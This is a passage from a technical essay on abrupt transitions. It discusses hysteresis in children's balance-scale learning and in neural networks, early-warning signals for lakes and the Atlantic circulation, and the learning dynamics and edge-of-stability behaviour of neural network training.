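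The study also found a possible early sign of transition. Some children answered "equal" to every question, even when the amounts differed, perhaps because they had overgeneralised a new discovery. Of the 27 uses of this strategy, 15 came from the 31 children in transition and 12 from other children. Seven of the 31 used it just before they began to answer correctly, so as an alarm it would have missed most of the transitions. Two other measures of variability, contradictory answers to repeated questions and alternation between strategies, did not distinguish the children in transition from the others.

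To test for hysteresis, an experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 centimetres long, and then shortened it in the same steps. Each time, the experimenter asked children how its weight compared with that of another ball. Of 65 children, 43 answered correctly every time, and 11 cases showed either hysteresis or a one-way jump. Van der Maas and Molenaar considered the result inconclusive.

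### Weights on a balance scale

Brenda Jansen and van der Maas ran a larger test with Piaget's balance-scale task, in which children look at weights on the two arms of a scale and predict which side will fall. Children using what psychologists call Rule I consider only the number of weights. Those using Rule II also consider the weights' distance from the centre, but only when the numbers are equal. *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (Jansen and van der Maas, 2001) reports two experiments, with 314 and 302 children aged 6 to 10.

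*A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) describes the first experiment in detail. Each child answered 40 questions on paper. In the hysteresis test, the two sides had equal numbers of weights, and the difference in distance grew step by step over several questions and then shrank again. A child who followed Rule I throughout would always answer "balance". A child with hysteresis would start to use distance when the difference became large, and would keep using it after the difference fell below the level at which they had started.

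Seven children showed this pattern. Another 26 switched to distance and never switched back, and 11 switched to distance and back at the same difference, as gradually growing sensitivity to distance would produce. Scores had two peaks with fewer children in between. But divergence did not appear. Jansen and van der Maas had expected the peaks to be more distinct with five weights on each side than with one, yet the two distributions did not differ significantly.

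Jansen and van der Maas concluded that four flags out of five strongly support a discontinuity. The hysteresis evidence is thin for so strong a conclusion. It comes from seven children, 2 per cent of the total, and for three of them the gap was a single step. A child whose answers are slightly random could produce a one-step gap by chance. Chance should also produce reversed gaps, in which a child switches back too early, so counting those would be a useful comparison. A simpler explanation for the one-way jumps is that some children may have learned during the test. In a control series, in which only the shade of the weights changed, nine children made a one-way jump and none showed hysteresis.

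### A network with the same two peaks

In 1989 James McClelland trained a small neural network on the balance scale, and its answers seemed to pass through stages similar to children's. The network had 20 input units for the weights and distances, four hidden units and two output units. The training examples over-represented scales with weights at equal distances from the center, so the network learned about weight first.

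Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) replicated these simulations in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was then the name for this approach to neural networks). Using tests based on catastrophe theory, they found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that such networks could not reproduce the positive results from children. The next year, Jansen and van der Maas reached a compatible result by a different method in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*. Models that sorted the network's answers into a few distinct groups, one for each rule, did not fit.

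*An Experimental Test of Rule-like Network Performance* (Raijmakers and Molenaar, 1996) describes the part of the 1996 study that tested whether the networks learned rules at all. Raijmakers and Molenaar varied the number of hidden units and the connections to them. A network first learned to choose between objects by, say, shape. Then either the right and wrong answers swapped, or colour became the feature that mattered. People over the age of six learn the swap faster than the change of feature, while animals learn the change of feature faster. Most of the networks behaved like the animals, which suggests that they had learned associations between particular inputs and answers. This result does not show how abruptly the networks learned.

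Schapiro and McClelland later gave the 1989 network nearly the same questions as Jansen and van der Maas had given the children. They tested ten copies repeatedly during training, in 560 sessions total. The scores had two peaks, and the dip between them was clearest on the six questions that all had the same difference in distance. But 16 per cent of sessions showed the pattern of gradual sensitivity, and none showed hysteresis or a one-way jump.

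The scoring rule helps explain how gradual learning produced two peaks in the scores. The network's output varies continuously, but the researchers counted it as "left side falls" only when one output unit rose above two-thirds. As the network slowly became more sensitive to distance, its outputs for similar questions crossed this threshold at about the same time, so its score rose from zero to six with few intermediate values. The network's change therefore looks like fast growth combined with a threshold in the scoring.

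The absence of hysteresis is weaker evidence. Signals in this network travel only from input to output, and the researchers froze its weights during each test. Its answer to a question therefore could not depend on the questions before it, so hysteresis was impossible, however abruptly the network had learned.

To allow for change during a test, Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and let the network adjust its attention to weight and distance after each answer to make its answers more definite. This extended network showed all four flags found in the children.

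| Pattern in the hysteresis test | Children | 1989 network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| One-way jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Forward and back at the same point | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

Schapiro and McClelland argue that the children and the extended network did not usually change discontinuously, though they accept that a few children may have changed abruptly. Among children who started with the typical Rule I score and improved between the first and last versions of a short test, 57 per cent ended with an intermediate score, compared with 89 per cent for the network.

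This weakens the claim that hysteresis is enough to prove a discontinuity, but it doesn't settle the question. The researchers added the noise and the attention mechanism after seeing the children's results. A feedback loop in which each answer reinforces the next can also create two stable states. The network's equations are known, so someone could check whether it has two stable states by calculating the resting states of its attention settings.

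Other kinds of network do have bifurcations. In networks whose units feed back on one another, activity settles into a resting state, and changing the connections can create or destroy such states. Raijmakers and Molenaar's 2004 paper describes a network of this kind in which the experimenters widened or narrowed the range of the connections, producing folds and changing how many units were active together. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) instead studies changes caused by learning. It maps the bifurcations of a three-neuron network in the space of its three connection weights, then overlays the path the weights follow during training.

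### How to test a training run

To apply these tests to modern training, researchers need to change a training setting and let the weights respond. The control can be the share of a given kind of data in the training mixture, but not the number of training steps, because of Guckenheimer's objection.

Suppose an experimenter raises the share of arithmetic problems from 0 to 10 per cent, one point at a time, and then lowers it again. At each level, the network trains until its error on arithmetic stops changing. If accuracy jumps up at 7 per cent but doesn't fall until 3 per cent, the result looks like hysteresis.

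A slow learner would also produce a gap. In a system with one valley that follows dx/dt = a − x, x lags behind a in both directions, and halving the speed at which a changes halves the gap. In the cusp with b = 3, the gap shrinks towards 4 but no further, however slowly a changes. The experimenter would therefore need to repeat the sweep at several speeds. Van der Maas's textbook describes a similar precaution in a perception study that varied the length of the trials to check that people weren't just slow to report a change. Very slow sweeps can hide a real gap, because the noise from random batches has more time to carry the network over the ridge.

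Many training runs lower the learning rate as they proceed, which would make the network slower to change on the way back, so the experimenter should hold the rate constant. A comparison run with a fixed mixture would show how much of the change comes from extra training alone, as the changing shades did for the children. A network might also keep its arithmetic when the share of arithmetic in the data reaches 0 per cent only because nothing in the remaining data pushes it to forget, and not because there is a second valley. The return half of the sweep therefore needs some pressure against the skill, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

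A simpler way to test for two coexisting states is to take one checkpoint from before the rise and one from after it, then train both on the same mixture with the same settings. If they converge, there was probably only one resting state. If they stay apart, the earlier network may be in a separate valley or on a long plateau. Making small changes to its weights can help to tell which. A network in a valley returns to where it was, but on a plateau a change in the right direction makes the rise happen sooner. In the earlier example of a skill growing at the rate u(1 − u), starting from one-thousandth instead of one-millionth cuts the time to reach 10 per cent from 11.6 units to 4.7.

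The other flags need different experiments.

| Flag | What the experimenter would do | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Save checkpoints often and use a measure that gives partial credit | Fast continuous growth |
| Two peaks | Train many copies with different random starts and compare them once they have settled | Measuring during the rise, when some copies are merely late |
| Inaccessibility | Reward an intermediate level of accuracy in reinforcement learning | A reward too weak to hold the network there |
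| Divergence | Repeat the mixture sweep at several values of a second setting, such as weight decay | A second setting that only changes the speed of learning |
| Larger fluctuations and responses, slower recovery | Nudge the weights at each level of the mixture and time the return | A change in the learning rate |

The divergence test could give a numerical prediction. If the second setting acts like b in the cusp, the hysteresis gap should narrow as b falls and vanish at the cusp point. Near that point, the gap should be proportional to the distance from it raised to the power 1.5, the same exponent as for the buckling beam.

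All this would take many more training runs than observing a single jump, so it would be practical to start with small networks and short fine-tuning runs. The experimenter could then use the thresholds from one sweep to predict those in the next, much as someone who has marked the diamond on Zeeman's toy can predict its later flips. Applying the thresholds to a larger network would be a new forecast, which the experimenter would have to write down before training that network.

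## Early warnings in lakes and in the Atlantic circulation

An experimenter who can move a control up and down can find a system's thresholds by crossing them. This is impossible with an ocean current and undesirable with a reservoir. Ecologists and climate scientists therefore tried to detect the last of Gilmore's flags, slower recovery, while a system was still in its old state. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, trace the idea in ecology to a 1984 paper by Wissel and date its revival to about 2004.

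Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues brought the idea of early warnings to a wide audience with *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). They considered critical points extremely difficult to predict, but suggested that the same warning signals might appear in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. These signals can be used without knowing the system's potential, so they seemed to offer a way round the main weakness of Zeeman's behavioural models.

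Lenton (2011) distinguishes knowing that an event could occur, judging that it is becoming more likely, and forecasting when it will happen. Most studies of lakes aim to show that a shift is becoming more likely, while the best-known study of the Atlantic circulation gives a date for one.

### Why variance and autocorrelation rise

The most direct way to measure recovery is to disturb the system and time its return. Where that is impractical, researchers rely on the small disturbances that weather and chance supply. Let x be the system's distance from its resting state, k its recovery rate and s the strength of the noise. For small distances,

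dx = −kx dt + s dW

where dW is a random kick with mean zero and variance dt. Two formulas follow from this equation.

- **Variance.** In a short time dt, the pull towards the resting state reduces the variance V by 2kV dt, and the kicks add s² dt. These balance when V = s²/(2k).
- **Autocorrelation.** This is the correlation between readings taken an interval T apart. Over that interval, the pull shrinks the old distance to a fraction exp(−kT) of itself, and the new kicks have nothing to do with the old distance. The autocorrelation is therefore exp(−kT).

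As k falls to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation rises to 1. The following numbers are for the cusp from the first section, with b = 3 and constant noise.

| a | Recovery rate k | Variance, relative to a = 0 | Autocorrelation for T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| 1.9 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 0.75 |

Unless the noise is very weak, the system will jump before anyone can measure the fivefold rise in the last row, because at a = 1.9 the ridge is only 0.02 higher than the valley.

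Researchers usually calculate both statistics over a moving window and check whether they trend upwards. They commonly measure the trend with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of values and runs from −1, if the later value is always lower, to 1, if it is always higher. Short windows give poor estimates. With 50 independent readings, an estimate of variance is typically wrong by about 20 per cent, which could hide much of the rise between a = 0 and a = 1. As the system nears the fold, slowing down also makes successive readings more alike, so a window of the same length contains less information.

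Another weakness of variance is that it depends on s, so a run of stormy years raises it even if k stays the same. The formula for autocorrelation doesn't contain s, which is why researchers like to see the two rise together. But if the disturbances become more persistent, as in a long drought, autocorrelation can rise without any loss of stability.

### When the signal fails

The derivation assumes that k falls slowly towards zero while the system stays near its resting state. Noise can break that assumption by causing a jump while k stays the same. If a stays at 1.5 in the cusp, the standard formula for escape over a barrier gives an average wait of about 1,200 units of time when s is 0.3 and about 80 when s is 0.4, although the recovery rate is 2.7 in both cases. Dakos and colleagues point out that real systems often combine the two causes. A drift towards the fold lowers the ridge, and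 noise then carries the system over it before it reaches the fold. In such cases, slowing down can indicate that the risk of a jump is growing, but not when the jump will happen.

Early warnings fail in a different way when the forcing is fast. The measurement window must be long enough to contain many recoveries but short enough that the control hardly changes within it. Each recovery takes longer as k falls, so both requirements are hardest to meet near the fold, where the signal should be strongest.

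Some transitions occur without a resting state weakening first. Karnatak, Kantz and Bialonski (2017), in *Early warning signal for interior crises in excitable systems*, simulated a pair of coupled nerve cells and a simple climate model. Both systems fluctuate irregularly within a limited range, which suddenly becomes much larger at a critical setting. Variance and autocorrelation, the usual warning statistics, stayed roughly constant up to that point. The largest fluctuation grew beforehand, and Karnatak and colleagues used its growth to estimate the critical setting, although estimates made farther from that setting placed it too early.

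Slowing down can also occur without a jump. When b = 0 in the cusp, the recovery rate falls to zero at a = 0, yet x passes smoothly through that point. A lake manager therefore can't tell from an alarm based on recovery whether to expect a collapse or a gradual change.

### Experiments on whole lakes

Ecologists think a shallow lake can settle into either a clear state dominated by plants or a murky one dominated by algae, with a fold between them as nutrients build up. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a recent review, describes shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory gives the most reason to expect critical slowing down.

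Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the signals by deliberately changing the food web of Peter Lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake at first, though it also held 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat other fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. They expected the bass to drive the small fish into hiding and then reduce their numbers, so that larger zooplankton would multiply and eat more of the algae. Earlier modelling had predicted that warning signals would appear after the first addition and continue until the new food web settled. For comparison, the researchers used a nearby lake that had the same weather and where bass already dominated.

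Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which indicates how much algae is present, every five minutes. Each day, the researchers calculated the variance and recovery rate of the daily data from the previous 28 days. Variance in Peter Lake was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, at times far above the reference lake's. The estimated recovery rate was close to zero for several weeks from early July 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll.

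This was a real prediction, because the researchers had said in advance which signals should appear and in which lake. But the lead time of more than a year is measured to the end of the transition. The bass produced more than a thousand young in 2009, and the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared. One reference lake also gives little evidence of how often false alarms would occur. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* described the result as "a validated statistical early warning system", but one pair of lakes is too little evidence for that claim. The article also notes that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring.

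A later experiment came closer to what a lake manager would need. Michael Pace and colleagues, reporting in 2017, decided in advance which indicator values would count as an alarm, then slowly added nutrients to two lakes and left a third alone. When the alarm came in one of the enriched lakes, they stopped adding nutrients, and its algae soon declined. The other enriched lake went on to have a large bloom. The alarm came early enough to act on, but stopping the nutrients then might have helped no matter what had prompted it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the indicators are a better guide to when to stop than a fixed limit on nutrients.

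### Long ecological records

Most ecosystems have no reference lake for comparison and no experimenter controlling the cause. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) tested variance and autocorrelation as warning signs on 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea. The records covered 55 kinds of organism and lasted 39 years on average. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each record and looked for turning points, where a population's trend changed between rising, falling and flat. They counted a warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

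With variance as the indicator, there were 170 cases of a warning, a turning point or both. A warning preceded a turning point in only 9 per cent of these cases, while 53 per cent were warnings with no turning point and 38 per cent were turning points with no warning. This means that about 15 per cent of the warnings were followed by a turning point, and about 20 per cent of the turning points were preceded by a warning. Autocorrelation did slightly better, at about 21 and 24 per cent. Burthe and colleagues also tested whether warnings and turning points were related in time in the 35 records that had turning points. They found a significant relationship in two, about as many as would be expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

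These results count against using the measures as general indicators of ecological change, but they test the theory less directly, because a population can stop growing without passing a fold. Burthe and colleagues included such changes because theory suggests that smooth transitions can produce warnings too.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, first asked which changes looked like folds. They examined 18 combinations, total phytoplankton and total zooplankton in each of nine lakes. To classify a change as a critical transition, they required an abrupt break over time, a matching break when they plotted plankton against environmental conditions, and two peaks in the distribution of plankton density. Only four of the 18 qualified. They then chose the methods of removing trends and seasonal cycles that made the warning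 indicators perform best in the lakes with transitions. Even so, most indicators did no better than chance, though those combining several species did slightly better than those using one.

Poor results may therefore mean either that the signals are unreliable or that few real shifts are of the kind they can warn of. The distinction makes little difference to someone who has to decide whether to act, because nobody knows before a shift what kind it will be.

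Gsell (2016) avoids some of this doubt by testing four indicators on five freshwater ecosystems that had undergone sudden, lasting shifts with well-understood causes. None of the indicators had good predictive value, according to the Wageningen University magazine Resource (2017). Gsell thought that daily or hourly measurements might do better than the weekly or fortnightly ones in these records. Scheffer told the magazine that he had already reached a similar conclusion. Because chance plays a part, he said, "a shift can never be predicted", although researchers can measure whether a system is becoming more or less resilient. His group now called the measurements indicators of resilience instead of early warning signals. In Lenton's terms, this means no longer forecasting when a shift will happen, while still making claims about how likely it is.

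### The prosecutor's fallacy

The published record looks much more favourable overall. Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that applied early warnings to real data. About 68 per cent reported that the warnings worked, only 3 per cent reported a clear failure, and the rest had mixed or inconclusive results. Dakos and colleagues advise caution because journals prefer positive results, many of the experiments were done in controlled laboratory conditions, and most studies looked back at transitions that were already known.

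Choosing records in hindsight does more damage than it may seem to. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares it with a Californian trial in which the prosecution argued that an innocent person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching a description. In a population of millions, several innocent people might match it, so the chance that someone who matches is innocent can be much higher than the chance that an innocent person matches. The California Supreme Court recognised that the prosecution had confused the two and reversed the guilty verdict in 1968.

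To show the same mistake in early warnings, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if its numbers fall below a threshold. They kept every parameter constant, so no fold was approaching and any collapse happened by chance. They then selected 266 populations that had collapsed and examined the period just before each collapse. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise in these populations, compared with a random sample of the simulations.

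Selecting only the populations that collapsed produces this pattern. A population that collapses by chance must first make an unusually long run of moves in one direction. Successive readings during such a run resemble one another and lie far from the average, which raises both statistics. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would conclude that the warnings had worked, even though no collapse was approaching before the chance run began. A more specific method, which fitted an equation for a system approaching a fold, raised no false alarms in the 266 cases. Boettiger and Hastings stress that this method is also vulnerable to the fallacy.

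Even without this bias, a study that includes only systems that collapsed can't measure the false-alarm rate. Researchers can fix this by keeping every run of an experiment, including those without a transition. This is possible with yeast, small lakes and neural networks, but not with the Earth's climate.

### How many alarms are right

The false-alarm rate matters most when transitions are rare. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm before 80 per cent of transitions and in 10 per cent of windows not followed by a transition. If transitions follow 2 per cent of windows, then 1,000 windows produce on average 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about 86 per cent of the alarms are false.

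| | Transition follows | No transition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 per cent, are correct. The monitor classifies 898 windows correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly, so overall accuracy is a bad way to judge a warning system. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of a transition from 2 to 14 per cent. That would justify an extra inspection, but perhaps not closing a fishery.

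Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining transitions. If the monitor caught every transition but kept its false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, 17 per cent of its alarms would be right. If it still caught 80 per cent of transitions but had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 62 per cent of its alarms would be right. The original monitor can also look far better in a test than in use. In a test where half the windows precede a transition, 89 per cent of its alarms would be right.

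### Classifiers trained on simulated bifurcations

Instead of choosing one statistic, many recent studies train a neural network to recognize an approaching transition. Few real systems provide enough transitions to train on, so researchers simulate thousands of them, along with stable runs in which no transition is approaching. They hope that bifurcations of the same type produce the same warning signs in simulations as in real systems such as hearts and lakes.

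In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023), Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues trained such a classifier to recognise five types of bifurcation in systems that change in steps. They tested it on simulations of five other models, in which half the runs approached a bifurcation. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random run that approached a bifurcation than to a random run that did not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier beat variance and autocorrelation on all five models.

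Bury and colleagues also tested the classifier on 46 recordings of clusters of embryonic chick heart cells treated with a drug. In 23 of them, the intervals between beats began to alternate between long and short. The classifier identified the correct type of bifurcation in 16 of these 23, but it was only slightly better than variance at predicting whether any transition was coming. Autocorrelation mostly fell before the change, as theory predicts for an alternating rhythm, so an alarm triggered by rising autocorrelation would have missed most cases.

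Early-warning classifiers perform worse when a new system differs more from their training simulations. Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, trained classifiers on a standard model of a magnet and applied them to simulations of dryland vegetation and sea ice, where the area under the curve reached 0.94 and 0.97. On abrupt shifts in four large climate models, it ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5, though some of those shifts may not have involved a critical transition. Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, trained classifiers on one or two of three simulated systems and tested them on each. The classifiers were accurate on the systems they had trained on but sometimes no better than random guessing on another. Useful warnings also came much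 later on unfamiliar systems, at most about 200 time steps ahead. In the lake study by O'Brien and colleagues, a recent classifier of this general kind performed poorly.

Tests of an early warning signal depend as much on the choice of stable runs as on the choice of transitions. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a classifier to detect flickering, in which noise moves a system back and forth between two stable states. In their stable test runs, they temporarily raised the noise without moving the system towards a transition. Variance then did little better than chance at distinguishing stable runs from flickering ones, while the classifier did well. On five real records, from hibernating dormice and the ancient climate of Ethiopia, the classifier detected flickering in three. The paper describes the other two as missed detections in one place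 and as avoided false alarms in another. Without a rule fixed beforehand for what counts as flickering, a failure to detect it can be counted for or against the classifier.

### A date for the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. It also carries salt north, which makes the northern water denser and helps it sink. A weaker current carries less salt, which can weaken it further. In simple models this feedback produces a fold. Continuous direct measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so researchers who want a longer record use sea surface temperatures south of Greenland instead.

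In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen used such temperatures from 1870 to 2020, corrected for global warming, to forecast when the circulation would collapse. Their best estimate was 2057, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. They fitted the simplest equation that has a fold and extended it into the future. Close to a fold, the square of the recovery rate k is roughly proportional to the control's remaining distance from the fold. If the control moves at a steady pace, k² therefore falls almost linearly with time, and the forecast is the date at which it reaches zero.

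The cusp shows how sensitive this method is to errors in the recovery rate. At a = 1 and a = 1.5, the squares of the recovery rate are 16.3 and 7.6. A straight line through them reaches zero at a = 1.93, close to the true fold at 2. But if the second recovery rate is 10 per cent too high or too low, the forecast can fall anywhere from 1.80 to 2.14, so the estimated distance to the fold ranges from 0.30 to 0.64, when the true distance is 0.5. An error of 10 per cent is modest for statistics from a short window, and this example assumes that the equation is right and the control steady.

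Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to forecast a date. They questioned whether past trends would continue as the equation assumes, whether temperatures in one region represent the whole circulation, and whether changes in the data distort the result. Ships took far fewer measurements in the nineteenth century than satellites and buoys do now, and the methods used to fill the gaps can change the variance of the record. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same approach to other temperature records and ways of representing the circulation, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

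This criticism shows that the temperature record can't be used to date a collapse, though the circulation could still collapse. Unlike most studies of past transitions, the 2023 forecast was fixed in advance and could turn out wrong, but a collapse at any time in a 70-year interval would be consistent with it. The confidence interval was also calculated by assuming that a fold exists and that the control parameter is moving steadily towards it, so it leaves out the largest doubts, which are about those assumptions.

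In 2009, Scheffer and colleagues wrote that people may discover where the thresholds are in systems that they can observe crossing them repeatedly, such as lakes (quoted in Kloor 2009, *Just Before Collapse*). But the instrumental record of the Atlantic contains no collapse, so researchers have to rely on physical models, and these disagree. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that the circulation weakened but survived extreme warming in 34 climate models. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues extended high-emission simulations beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation eventually shut down.

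## Linear networks and loss spikes, where the transition can be calculated

The developers of a neural network know exactly how its weights change at each step because they wrote the rule, whereas climate scientists disagree about the equations that govern the Atlantic circulation. Researchers have used such rules to calculate in advance when a simple network will learn each feature of its data and how sharply the loss can curve before training becomes unstable.

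### How well training fits the theory

Critics of Zeeman's behavioural models complained that nobody could write down a potential for a riot or a market. In AI training, the loss is the potential, and a developer can calculate it and its slope at any setting of the weights. But catastrophe theory also assumes that the system always follows the steepest path downhill, and real training differs from this in several ways.

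The update rule also matters, as do the noisy batches, overshooting steps and shifting reinforcement learning loss mentioned in the first section. Many developers use momentum, which adds a share of the previous updates to each new one and can carry the weights past a minimum of the loss. Adam, a common update rule for language models, uses momentum and also divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Momentum and Adam don't move the points where the loss is flat, but they change which of these points are stable.

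Symmetry causes a different problem. Suppose a network multiplies its input first by a weight *v* and then by a weight *w*. Only the product *vw* affects the output, so doubling *v* and halving *w* leaves the loss unchanged. The best settings therefore form a curve instead of a single point, and the loss is flat along that curve. Thom's theorem excludes such potentials as special cases because the slightest change could remove the flatness, but here the network's design preserves it. Gan (2026) explains in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* that modern networks almost always have flat directions like this, so the standard analysis of an isolated minimum doesn't apply to them.

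Guckenheimer's objection to treating time as a control also applies here, but the learning rate, weight decay, data mixture and network size are real controls.

A few researchers still apply catastrophe theory by name. In *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, Ashour uses it with statistical mechanics to study why single neurons in toy models respond to several unrelated features. Ashour aims to explain this behaviour and find ways to reduce or exploit it, not to forecast when it will appear.

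### When a linear network learns each feature

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli, gives a formula for when a two-layer linear network learns each feature of its training data. The features are independent components of the correlations between inputs and correct outputs, and each has a strength *s*. In data about living things, a strong feature might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

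For each feature, the network has one effective weight in each layer, and its response *u* is the product of the two. Training moves *u* towards *s*. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so while both are tiny, neither moves much. If the two weights start out equal, then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Starting from a small value u₀, the network has half learned the feature at

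t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

The table gives the times for u₀ = 0.001, in units of τ.

| Strength *s* | 10 per cent learned | Half learned | 90 per cent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

A researcher can calculate these times before training starts, taking *s* from the data, u₀ from the initial weights and τ from the learning rate. The formula can therefore be used on data that no network has been trained on, whereas predicting that a change will come at the same step as last time requires an earlier run. The forecast is still roughly right when the inputs are moderately wrong. For *s* = 1, a 10 per cent error in *s* changes the half-learned time by 8 or 9 per cent, and a tenfold error in u₀ changes it by about a third.

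Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli compared the formula with simulated networks that learned 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output values. One network was linear but started from small random weights, so its features competed, which the formula ignores. The other was nonlinear, because its hidden units' outputs levelled off for large inputs. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both, though competition and nonlinearity delayed learning. The researchers warn that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

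As in the plateau example from the first section, *u* rises without a bifurcation, and critical slowing down can't serve as a warning. The network also doesn't need noise to escape a poor solution, because every resting state in these linear networks except the best is a saddle, with at least one direction leading downhill.

The same network does have a bifurcation if someone varies weight decay. Suppose that weight decay pulls each weight towards zero at a rate *g*. With τ = 1 and two equal weights of size *w*, training follows

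dw/dt = (s − g)w − w³

This is the cusp equation from the first section, with *a* = 0 and *b* = *s* − *g*. If *g* is larger than *s*, the network can't learn the feature. As *g* falls below *s*, the learned response rises smoothly from zero in proportion to *s* − *g*.

A third layer makes the change abrupt. The equation becomes dw/dt = sw² − gw − w⁵, and the response is now *w*³. For *s* = 1, the learned state disappears when *g* rises past 0.47, and the response drops from 0.25 to zero. Lowering *g* doesn't restore the learned state, because zero is stable for every positive *g*. An experimenter could look for this hysteresis by sweeping weight decay up and down. Liu Ziyin and Masahito Ueda proved in 2023 that deep linear networks can have both continuous and abrupt transitions, as Yang notes in the paper on feature emergence described in the first section.

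The linear theory can't yet predict when a language model will gain an ability, because nobody has a list of the features in its training data or knows how strong they are. Researchers are extending the theory towards more realistic networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, by calculating how linear modules inside them train.

### When the steps are too long for the valley

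Training can also become unstable because its steps are too long. Suppose that the slope at a distance *x* from the bottom of a valley is *cx*, where *c* is the curvature. One training step with learning rate *h* moves the weight from *x* to

(1 − hc)x

With *h* = 0.01 and a curvature of 190, each step overshoots the bottom and moves the weight from *x* to −0.9*x*, so it still converges to the bottom. With a curvature of 210, each step moves the weight to −1.1*x*, and after 50 steps its distance from the bottom has grown 117-fold. The boundary between convergence and divergence is a curvature of 2/*h*, which is 200 here.

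The instability at this threshold comes from the finite steps. The valley remains, and a system that slid down it continuously would settle at the bottom however steep the sides, so this instability is not on Thom's list. Gan treats it as a flip bifurcation, in which a resting state is replaced by an oscillation between two points. As with the drug-treated heart cells in the previous section, autocorrelation falls before the change instead of rising, here towards −1.

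Training itself tends to move networks toward this threshold. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise from random batches. The sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, usually kept rising until it reached 2/*h*.

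In one run with *h* = 0.01, they paused training when the sharpness reached 200. After they resumed, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillation was at first too small to affect the loss, which kept falling for about 215 steps before it spiked. The network then recovered. Its sharpness stayed close to the threshold, and its loss fluctuated from step to step but fell in the long run. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

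In another run, the experimenters cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped near the new threshold. This is good evidence for the theory, because the calculation gave the new threshold in advance and the experimenters changed a real control parameter.

The update rule also affects the threshold. The table gives the highest stable curvature for *h* = 0.01 and the usual momentum of 0.9.

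| Update rule | Formula | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/h | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | 3.8/h | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | 1.36/h | 136 |
| Adam | 38/h | 3,800, after dividing the curvature by the recent gradient size |

Polyak and Nesterov momentum evaluate the gradient at different points. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness levelled off at the threshold calculated for each method.

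### Why training recovers

On a simple valley with constant curvature, the oscillations would grow for ever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why a network recovers instead. Let *x* be the displacement along the sharpest direction and *y* the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/*h*. From one step to the next,

x → −(1 + hy)x

y → y + h(α − βx²/2)

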